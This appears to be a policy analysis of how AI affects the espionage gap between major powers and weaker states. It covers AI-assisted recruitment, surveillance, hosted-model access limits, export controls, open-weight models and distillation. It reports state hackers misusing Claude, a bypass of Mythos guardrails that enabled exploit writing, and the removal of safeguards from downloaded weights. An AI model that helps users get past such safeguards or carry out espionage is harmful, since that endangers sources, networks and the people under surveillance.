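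Iran has tried the same kind of remote contact with ordinary Israelis. SCSP cites a 2024 disclosure by Israel's security service that Iranian officers had set up online profiles posing as Israelis, including fake job recruiters in Haifa and Jerusalem. Israeli prosecutors have since charged dozens of people with doing paid tasks for Iranian handlers, such as photographing military sites. A state without an embassy in Israel can therefore find people there willing to help it, but they mostly report what they can see from the street, and Israel catches many of them.

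### Software that assists case officers

To address the limits of remote contact, SCSP proposes that software begin relationships and people take them over. It held workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and technology companies in 2025, and its recommendations cover the next one to three years. In a fictional scenario set in 2028, a system called MARA detects that a researcher at a foreign ministry is anonymously posting doubts about his government's policy. With an officer's permission, MARA chats with him on a technical message board for about a week. The officer then takes over and meets him while posing as a corporate recruiter, with MARA sending her prompts through a device she wears.

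One officer could supervise dozens of such conversations. SCSP wants a named person to approve the choice of target, the formal recruitment and any dangerous task. It also wants a second officer to examine each operation for signs that the other side has noticed it or is using its own AI.

The handover from software to a human officer is the weakest point of the plan. SCSP believes that software can build rapport over months, but also that persuading someone to betray his country is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". If so, the officer has to do the persuading in a relationship that the source formed with the software. SCSP warns that a source who learns he risked his life on the word of a machine may stop cooperating. It reports no trial, so nobody outside the services knows how often a source would keep cooperating with the human officer. The Syrian operation resembles the first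 half of the scenario, but the public record of it ends just before the point where an officer would take over.

Mass use would also make each approach less persuasive. Mulligan separates the evidence in a message from the pure persuasion. As machines get better at persuasion, a sensible reader gives less weight to messages from people he has not met. An engineer may reply to one flattering letter from a foreign conference organiser, but if he gets twenty a week he will probably ignore them all. Services that can still send a person to his city would then regain their advantage.

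The plan suits the United States, which has case officers in most capitals to take over the conversations. SCSP suggests that China uses AI to compensate for having fewer experienced officers abroad than Russia. It cites a Microsoft official's remark about operatives who struggle with foreign cultures, but the remark comes from an article about propaganda, so it is only indirect evidence on recruitment. SCSP also recommends sharing such tools with the Five Eyes and other friendly services. A small ally could then gain a lot, while a weaker state outside those partnerships would have to build its own tools.

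### Cheaper surveillance of foreign officers

Following a trained intelligence officer without his noticing takes many people. If each of three daily shifts needs eight watchers, who each work five days a week, following one officer every day takes about 34 people. A capital with 50 suspected foreign officers would need almost 1,700. Mulligan says only the most capable adversaries have been able to mount effective surveillance regularly. In most other places, case officers from major powers could meet their sources with fairly little risk.

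Cameras and phones remove much of that cost. Cameras outside an officer's home and at the railway station record his movements for years, and software can search the recordings for his face. Mulligan expects AI to pick out a possible brush pass, in which two people hand something over as they walk past each other. It could then identify the other person by his face and start watching him too. Phone companies already record which handsets were near which masts, so a security service can look for a handset that is often near a foreign diplomat's.

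Records also let investigators trace an officer's activities after the fact. Officers used to take long, roundabout routes to a meeting to check that nobody was following them, but SCSP points out that cameras now film the whole route, so nobody needs to follow. An officer who leaves his phone at home creates a suspicious gap in its data. Old photographs online can connect a false name with a real one, which undermines the traditional rule of one false identity per country. Even a service as large as the FBI is finding it hard to adapt. According to SCSP, the FBI ranks this kind of pervasive surveillance among its most serious risks, yet the Justice Department's inspector general called the bureau's response "disjointed and inconsistent".

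A weaker state can now afford much of this surveillance. Mali's Lakana 360 system already infers secret meetings. Anthropic found that an Iran-linked user had Claude design parts of a system that combines number-plate readers with equipment that collects identifiers from nearby phones. Such a system could link an embassy car to the phones that regularly travel near it.

AI surveillance probably narrows the gap, because it protects secrets that major powers used to learn from human sources. Suppose a major power gets 20 useful reports a year from sources in a weaker state, and the weaker state gets 2 from sources in the major power. If new surveillance halves both, the ratio stays at 10 to 1, but the difference falls from 18 reports to 9. If the major power already had good surveillance, as China did, only the major power's reports are halved, and the ratio falls to 5 to 1.

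It is less certain whether states use the systems this way. Anthropic describes the Iranian platform as a tool for domestic mass surveillance. Another Iranian organisation, which fed its findings into a shared case-management system called Arman, claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The files recorded people's beliefs and criminal records, and Anthropic's examples of targets are mostly opponents of the government and members of minorities. A security service whose analysts spend their time on critics has less time for foreign officers, although it can still use the cameras and databases against them.

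### Cover and ordinary behaviour

Mulligan's best example of what surveillance misses is a dead drop in a discarded paper cup. People in every city drop cups in the street, and occasionally one of them is a case officer. Suppose people in a capital drop 50,000 cups a day and one cup hides a memory card. Software that correctly dismissed 99.9 percent of the innocent cups would still leave about 50 to check every day, and it has no obvious way to tell the innocent cups from the one with the card.

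The task is easier if the security service knows who the officers are. If it has identified 50, and each drops a cup once a week, it has about seven cups a day to inspect. Mulligan concludes that protecting an officer's cover, the false job or identity that explains his presence, will matter more than ever. He expects more officers to work outside embassies, for instance as business people. He also warns that small mistakes will become dangerous, such as setting a cup down more carefully than a litterer would.

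A broken cover can expose an officer's sources, as Penkovsky's case illustrates. By the usual account, Soviet counterintelligence found him by following Janet Chisholm, the wife of a British intelligence officer in Moscow, who collected his material in parks and shops. George Blake, a Soviet spy in the British service, had worked with her husband in Berlin, so Moscow probably knew to watch the couple. In the 1990s the CIA instructor Harold Nicholson sold Moscow the names of trainees. Mulligan calls that leak manageable at the time but thinks a similar one today could be catastrophic, because software could search for every name at once.

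Stolen databases can expose intelligence officers under cover without the help of a traitor. American officials blame Chinese hackers for the theft of security-clearance files on about 21.5 million people, which the US government disclosed in 2015. A diplomat who is missing from the files when all his colleagues appear in them may be an intelligence officer. A weaker state with good cameras but no such files still has to guess whom to watch. China therefore gets more than such a state from the same surveillance software, as it does from software that analyses call records.

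AI may also help case officers evade surveillance. Mulligan notes that the software businesses use to choose a site for a new shop could help an officer choose a meeting place. But the security service could run the same software and wait there, so he advises officers to add their own odd, personal judgement to its recommendations. Services with long experience of a city have more of that judgement to draw on.

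### Invented reports

As meeting sources in person becomes more dangerous, intelligence services will probably do more of their work remotely, where fabrication is easiest. Without AI, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile weapons laboratories and told it to German intelligence, and the United States used it to justify invading Iraq in 2003. Mulligan fears that a model could now give anyone with a plausible job title a backstory and an endless supply of reports, based on real names, real departments and the person's own earlier claims. Convincing fake photographs and documents used to require an intelligence agency's help.

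Lie-detection software is a weaker defence against invented reports than its accuracy scores suggest. Mulligan cites a system that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field. Suppose 50 of a service's 1,000 sources are inventing their reports. At 98 percent accuracy, the software catches 49 of them and wrongly flags 19 honest sources. At 80 percent, it catches 40 and wrongly flags 190, so more than four in five of the people it flags are telling the truth. A service that drops an honest source in a foreign ministry could lose its only access to that ministry.

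A weaker state that uses AI to build a network of human sources quickly will have no history with them and few intercepts or images to check their reports against. The new sources will therefore be less reliable, which will offset part of the gain from having more of them.

### Surveillance systems as targets

A security service that records everyone's movements also creates a record that foreign hackers can steal. The Russian operator that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 found flaws in camera-streaming services, listed their users and collected the tokens that gave it access to live pictures. A foreign service with access to a capital's cameras can learn which streets they don't cover, when a minister leaves home and who is watching its own officers. Beijing could similarly have learned from Salt Typhoon's access to American wiretap systems which of its officers and sources the FBI suspected.

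Weaker states are most exposed to the theft of surveillance data because they tend to collect it before they can protect it. A hacker who copied Mali's central platform could identify potential human sources in Bamako better than any foreign case officer working on foot. The records would show which officials have debts, affairs or relatives abroad. A major power that lost its sources in the city to the new surveillance could use the records to choose whom to approach next, and could approach them when they travelled outside the country.

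## Who may use the strongest hosted models

Mali's phone platform, the approach to Uyghurs in Syria and the Russian thefts from drone makers all relied on Anthropic accounts, which the company closed once it found them. A government can also order a company to cut customers off. Companies and governments therefore decide which states can use a hosted model, how strong a model they get and how soon. If they keep the best models from weaker states, AI could widen the intelligence gap between states even while ordinary models become cheap everywhere.

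### Country lists, ownership rules and identity checks

In spring 2026, OpenAI's list of places where customers may use its API included 188 countries and territories. It omitted only eight members of the United Nations: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. In June 2026, Google's list for its Gemini API included Venezuela but not Afghanistan or Myanmar. Mali is on both lists. Most weaker states can therefore buy access to the models they want, and the lists mainly exclude governments that Washington treats as adversaries. Two of those, China and Russia, have stronger intelligence capabilities than almost any country on the lists.

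| Company | Rule for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No ChatGPT or API; it may block accounts used there and blocks customers who pay from there | Stricter API blocking from 9 July 2024; rules current in December 2026 |
| Google | No Gemini API or AI Studio, its tool for developers | List of June 2026 |
| Anthropic | No commercial services, and none for companies that owners there control, wherever they operate | Ownership rule from September 2025 |

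Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reported OpenAI's July 2024 change after developers complained of blocked traffic. Google lists the countries it supports, but on the same page it suggests that people elsewhere try Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses.

OpenAI seems to judge customers largely by where they connect and how they pay. Its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns travellers that they may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, even with a valid account. But a company's location does not reveal who owns it. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese firms were still using its services through subsidiaries abroad. It now bars any organisation that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with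 headquarters in an unsupported region. A Singapore firm that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese parent is therefore barred, whatever the nationality of its staff. The Decoder called this the first such rule from a major American AI company.

Anthropic justifies its access restrictions by arguing that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with the security services, regardless of what their staff want. If that is right, the same law lets those services demand access to models made by Chinese developers, the only serious competitors to American developers.

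Companies also check individual customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to help the company verify who they are and what they use the service for. Anthropic can suspend customers if it reasonably believes they have broken its rules. For a few uses, it asks for a government photo ID and a live selfie, or for an organisation's registration number, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. These ID checks help against people who open accounts in invented names. They would probably not have caught the consultant in Bamako, who could have passed honestly because a passport does not show that a customer's client is an intelligence service.

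American sanctions are the reason companies exclude Iran and North Korea, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to pass its services on to anyone under those sanctions. For China, the companies have probably gone further than the law required. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that the US Commerce Department had long held, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Under that interpretation, a company could have sold a Chinese customer access to a hosted model without an export licence, and could have dropped its own ban whenever it chose.

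### What the limits achieve

Russia is on none of the lists, and GTG-20006 used Claude at nearly every stage of its spying. Unauthorised users have reached American models through foreign subsidiaries and stolen account keys. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which access came through a contractor. The limits still hinder unauthorised users, who have to hide and can lose an account at any moment.

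How much a ban limits an operator's access depends on how fast the company finds the account. If an account lasts twelve weeks and the operator then needs a week to get another, the operator has the model 92 percent of the time. To cut that to 50 percent, the company would have to find every account within a week of its opening.

The effect of a ban also depends on whether the operator's tools need the model while they run. GTG-20006 can no longer automatically rebuild detected malware once its account closes, at least until it connects another model. Lakana 360 runs without Claude, so after the ban ANSE only had to find someone else to repair and extend it. Bans therefore do more damage to hackers who depend on live models than to services that have used a model to build tools that run without it. This gives a state that expects to lose its account a strong reason to build such tools beforehand.

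Selective release is a stronger measure because it keeps a model from most people. Fable and Mythos models are almost absent from the misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026, but timing may explain part of that. The reported cases ended in August. Fable 5 went on sale only in June and, after an interruption, was available for the last two months of the period, which left little time for attackers to misuse it or for the company to catch them.

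The attackers in those cases did not need the best models. Anthropic thinks commentators worry too much about AI finding new software flaws in bulk. It sees a greater danger in AI speeding up every stage of an attack, from research to sorting stolen files, which its ordinary models already do. Rules that restrict the strongest hacking models may therefore withhold the help that matters less to a small service, except when it wants to get into a well-defended network, where an unknown flaw may be the only way in.

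### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to the company, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair their systems. OpenAI followed with a limited release of its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

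In June Anthropic launched two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that only days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, including citizens of allied countries and its own foreign employees. The company said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off both models completely late that night.

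The order reportedly followed a warning from another American company. Researchers had found a way to bypass the safety guardrails, which would let a user find unknown flaws and write working attacks that exploit them. On 26 June the department exempted "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved it for some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the controls ended on 30 June. In an announcement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic promised to begin restoring service the next day.

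Export controls normally apply to things that cross a border, such as chips, program code or technical drawings. Mayer Brown considers it novel to apply them to an AI model itself and to treat use over the internet as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought the department lacked that power. The letter also invoked rules against helping military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

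The episode lasted 18 days, but it matters to the gap between states mainly because it showed that the US government can cut off other governments' access to the models. Iran's hackers lost nothing because they had never had lawful access, while a ministry in Ottawa or Tokyo that had bought access lost it overnight. No other government could have done this to the United States, because none has Anthropic, OpenAI or Google under its jurisdiction.

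### How long the strongest models stay restricted

Selected users had Mythos Preview by mid-April. Fable 5 went on sale to ordinary customers about two months later, and was back on sale from the start of July, about eleven weeks after the Preview. The reported bypass of its guardrails suggests that Fable 5 had much the same kind of hacking ability as the Preview. Ordinary customers therefore got a strong model within three months of the Preview, but not its full hacking ability, which Anthropic still tried to withhold.

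Other measures give similar or somewhat longer intervals. On 26 June another developer, at the government's request, limited its newest models to a small group of partners and expected wider release within weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, already offered a system that it said matched Mythos by switching between publicly available models. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times report, says officials in Washington estimate that China is about half a year behind in developing the most powerful models.

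The square-root calculation gives a rough idea of how much such a lead matters. When both states had 100 units of AI labour, the major power's output was 4.3 times the weaker state's. Suppose a restricted model doubles the major power's AI labour to 200 units for three months, after which both states have the same model again. The ratio over the whole year rises only slightly, to 4.5.

The result changes if the major power uses its three-month head start to get into networks it could not reach before. If its access rises permanently from 100 to 150, the ratio settles at 5.2 to 1 even after the weaker state has caught up in models. Hackers who enter a ministry's network in May can still be reading its mail in December. A short lead matters much more in hacking than in translation or report writing, where the advantage ends once everyone has the tool.

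Glasswing's purpose, however, is defensive, and its members use the same weeks to fix the flaws. When Microsoft or a browser maker repairs its product, a foreign ministry that installs the update also benefits. But nobody in the programme is likely to examine a tax system or identity registry that a small government commissioned for itself, and such systems can hold a country's most sensitive records.

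### American agencies as early users

The NSA was reportedly among the first 40 or so organisations to get Mythos Preview. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency first used the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then explored using it for offence. In early June the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (summarised in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). It is unclear whether the engineers help with live operations or only adapt the model for the agency's use.

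By August, current and former officials were describing tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Antipov lists the targets as infrastructure in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and says the NSA had permission to use several versions of the model experimentally. The agency was also checking American military networks for weaknesses, and Constantin (2026) quotes an American official as saying that the model had already found vulnerabilities in classified systems during an authorised test.

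This is the best public evidence of how a major power uses the strongest models, though it doesn't prove that the NSA has obtained any foreign secrets with Mythos. It covers both offense and defense, because the agency looks for ways into other states' networks and for holes in its own. No small intelligence service appears to have comparable access. An Iranian hacker with a hidden account uses a model that refuses some of his requests, and he could lose access at any time, while the NSA has had the developer's staff on site.

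The US government's lead in access may also become routine. An executive order of 2 June asks AI developers to let American agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary and the stated purpose is safety, but any developer that agrees will give the US government access to each new model about a month before foreign governments can buy it.

### Allies and middle powers

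Some allies received early access. Britain's AI Security Institute received Mythos Preview and in April published an evaluation of its performance in simulated attacks. Anthropic offered the model to the European Union after talks, and OpenAI decided to let the European Commission use GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic also reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to banks and markets. Anthropic has since extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

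Chatham House noted on 3 June that the rest of the world was still shut out. It fears that most governments and central banks will come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity. It sees two options for middle powers. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for the best models and help with infrastructure. Or they can coordinate with one another by sharing warnings, setting up joint response teams and bargaining collectively with the companies.

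The paper warned that alignment with the United States guarantees nothing in a crisis. Nine days after its publication, the Commerce Department's order shut out allied citizens along with everyone else. The order lasted less than three weeks and did not target allies, but it illustrates the risk well. Washington could interrupt the service again for reasons unrelated to the governments that rely on it.

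A network of middle powers can warn its members about an attack and may win better terms from the companies, but it still has no model of its own. Chatham House doubts that the next advance on the scale of Mythos will come from outside the United States or China. Sakana has tried to address this with a product it advertises as free of export-control risk, but the product uses American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. That protects a customer if one company withdraws, but not if Washington restricts them all. Models that a government can download and keep would protect it better, but their quality would be somewhat lower.

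Dependence also affects what a middle power can hide. If the NSA can search foreign networks with Mythos and the owners of those networks cannot, the owners will learn of their weaknesses after a potential attacker does. Germany and France probably don't expect an imminent break-in by the NSA, although Edward Snowden's disclosures gave Germans some reason to. They do have to expect one by Russia, whose hackers have weaker models but plenty of skill. Late access to models mostly slows these countries' repairs, while a government that Washington considers hostile has to use the oldest tools to defend itself against the strongest attacker.

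### Whether large agencies adopt too slowly

Large agencies, however, may waste their privileged access. Secret material cannot go to an ordinary internet service, so a company has to install its model on closed networks, and large bureaucracies take a long time to buy anything. In the square-root calculation, such a delay reduces the major power's advantage more than a short lead increases it. If the weaker state has its 100 units of AI labour all year and the major power gets its own only after six months, the ratio over the year falls to 3.6 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 with the three-month lead.

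The American record gives this argument some support. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the military stopped using the company's tools in Project Maven. In mid-July the Air Force told its big contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and command software by 1 September, then told them a month later that they did not have to yet. The June export order cut off even favoured users, including parts of the NSA, which lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). In April Axios noted that the military was widening its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they endangered national security.

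But the quarrel did little to slow the most capable users. The NSA had access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had blacklisted Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the White House was in talks about wider federal use that same month. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI* says the Financial Times found a formal exception to the Pentagon's ban, and a recently departed senior official told reporters that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Customers with billions to spend can also switch suppliers after a dispute, and the military says it has replaced Claude almost completely elsewhere with other companies' frontier models.

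The delay affected defence more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, did not have Mythos, although more than 40 companies and organisations did. The administration had cut the agency's capacity over the previous year, but it is unclear whether that was the reason. If this pattern is general, slow adoption hinders a major power's efforts to protect its own secrets more than it hinders its spying. A weaker state's hackers, using ordinary models, would then have their best chance against the civilian ministries and companies that the NSA does not guard.

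## Open-weight models, distillation and chip export controls

The United States ended all foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. A state that American companies refuse to serve can still use AI if it has a good open-weight model and enough chips to run it. These models are usually free, but the chips are expensive and the United States tries to control who can buy them.

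### What Kimsuky set up on its own machines

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians described how Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group that spies on governments and foreign-policy experts, was preparing to use AI. Genians had spent months studying the servers the group uses to control infected computers. The hackers also tested malware, managed stolen data and experimented with AI software on those servers, and the logs recorded much of this.

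The logs contained traces of three free programs that run open-weight models locally, so that no outside company sees what the user types. The hackers had set up document search in one of them, which finds passages relevant to a question in a chosen collection of files and gives them to a model to write the answer. An intelligence service could use this to search a stolen mailbox. An officer could ask in Korean what a ministry's staff had written about a coming summit and get the relevant lines from 50,000 messages in English.

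Genians found the database file that the program creates when a user sets up this feature, but does not say which documents the hackers connected to the feature. The group had also collected Whisper, OpenAI's free speech recognition model, and a Korean tutorial on turning recordings into text. Genians thinks the two tools together could ease the group's shortage of people to read and listen to what it steals.

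The rest of the evidence suggests that the group was inexperienced with AI. Much of what it had saved was Korean blog pages on how to build AI into ordinary programs, and Genians found no sign that it was training its own models. In October, Microsoft placed the same group low on its scale of AI adoption.

Kimsuky also kept using ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not serve North Korea. One operator wrote a technical question in Korean, translated it with Google Translate and pasted the English version into ChatGPT. It would make sense for the group to use local models for stolen documents and a better hosted model for questions that reveal little. Its continued use of ChatGPT also suggests that it did not think its local models were good enough for everything.

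### How far the downloadable models lag

The most recent figure comes from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. On 16 October 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it scored as well as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had published a similar estimate in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, with hosted models on 70 short hacking problems and on simulated networks. On the hacking problems, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the main simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 well below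 the strongest American models, though probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released.

In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models appear to lag closed models by less on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, than on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which probably explains the difference.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
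|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

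These figures are not falling steadily towards zero. Intelligence work probably resembles the private tests, since no developer has tuned a model to a particular ministry's files. Six to ten months is a reasonable range.

Whether a lag of six or seven months is long depends on what happens during it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. If open models do, and the lag stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability around the end of 2026. In the meantime, partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme have had time to repair their products, while small governments have had no comparable model for examining their own systems.

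The lag also depends on the user's hardware. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, as by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip holds 141 gigabytes, so it takes about 20 of them just to load Kimi K3, or about 10 if the user compresses the parameters to half a byte each.

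A service that has only gaming computers needs a much smaller model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer chips reached frontier performance within a year. So a service with a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of good chips might be half a year behind on hacking, while one with a single gaming PC would be up to a year behind, and neither needs permission to use the model.

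### Intelligence work that open models already do

Open-weight models already handle most of the reading and writing in an intelligence service. Translating and summarising stolen emails does not require the newest model. Mali's Lakana 360 platform uses a model running on the intelligence service's own machines to write dossiers. Whisper transcribes the major languages well enough to make recordings searchable, although Bambara is still a problem.

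Open-weight models can also do a good deal of hacking. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, professional testers made nearly three times as many findings with a DeepSeek model. On AISI's short problems, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved all of RAND's simulated attacks for less than $20. On the simulated network, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after Anthropic caught the Chinese group GTG-1002 running most of its espionage through Claude. A sanctioned intelligence service could therefore download a model at least as capable as the one that group used, without opening an account.

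The most worrying result concerns security fixes, whose code browser makers often publish before the update reaches users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, a total that any intelligence service can afford.

Long break-ins are harder for open-weight models. In AISI's main simulated network, a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, even though the network had no defenders. Getting deep into a guarded foreign ministry probably still takes experienced people as well as a model. North Korea, Iran and Russia have such people, but most weaker states do not.

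The developers' safeguards do little to restrict users. AISI reports that they barely impeded its tests, and a user who has the model weights can remove them.

### Copying a stronger model through its answers

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, and American officials accuse them of getting part of that strength by distillation. In distillation, a company sends a large set of prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to be as likely as possible to give the same answers. After enough training, the weaker model answers similar prompts much as the stronger one would.

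A developer that distills a stronger model never sees that model's parameters and learns only from its responses to prompts. The developer also needs a decent model to start with. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation legitimate in itself, since AI companies routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The company objects to rivals using it on Claude through fraudulent accounts.

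In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic described a larger campaign to two senators in a letter of 10 June. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out long tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

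Over 45 days, that averages 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 26 per account. A busy programmer can easily use Claude that much, which helps explain why the campaign lasted six weeks.

The campaign also collected far less text than a large model is trained on. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), the campaign collected about 29 billion tokens, whereas the largest models train on trillions. So distillation probably can't replace ordinary training on huge amounts of text, though it can supply good examples for the later stage, in which a model learns to apply what it learned earlier.

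On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory of systematic distillation since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies believe the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than a month in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so either distillation works very quickly or Fable 5 contributed little to K3.

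The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes their phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than saying the government directed the activity. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's progress in AI.

The word "core" is difficult to test from outside. Anthropic can count exchanges but cannot see how the companies used them, and it has a commercial interest in portraying its rivals as copiers. Copied models fail to reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to an April White House memorandum reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The open models' general lag did not shrink between October 2025 and May 2026, although Anthropic saw very large campaigns in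 that period, but distillation may have kept the lag from growing.

The distillation accusation matters for weaker states because the Chinese companies publish many of the resulting models, so anything they copied from Claude or ChatGPT becomes available in North Korea, Iran and Mali. Even if Anthropic refuses to serve North Korea, a few months later a North Korean hacker may be running a model trained partly on Claude's answers. If American companies stopped distillation, they would slow down the Chinese developers and everyone who downloads their models. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* argues that they are unlikely to succeed.

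The agencies suggest that companies quietly degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers, but The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers without knowing. A small foreign ministry that sends a lot of text through an American model could get faulty translations and have no reason to double-check them.

### The American chip rules at the end of 2026

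The United States has more control over chips than over models, because chips are physical objects and American companies design the best ones. Since 2022, companies have needed a licence to send top AI chips to China from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and its default was to refuse.

Washington relaxed its export policy in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. One condition is that the chips are on sale in the United States. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the change covers chips somewhat below the current best. The most advanced chips still face presumed refusal.

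Later in the year Washington moved to close loopholes in the rules. On 31 May the bureau stated that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence even when they operate outside China, for example in Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). In November it issued a rule on rented computing (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

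The Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet is not an export. The November rule avoids this legal difficulty by attaching the condition to the chips in the data centre, which cross a border, rather than to the customer's use.

The rule's start date is unclear. The law firm Morrison Foerster and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) both report that the whole rule took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

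The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau fears buyers there will pass them on to China. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but Brazil's government, which is under no embargo, may now need Washington's approval to equip its own data centre. The June order on Anthropic's models had a similar side effect on allies.

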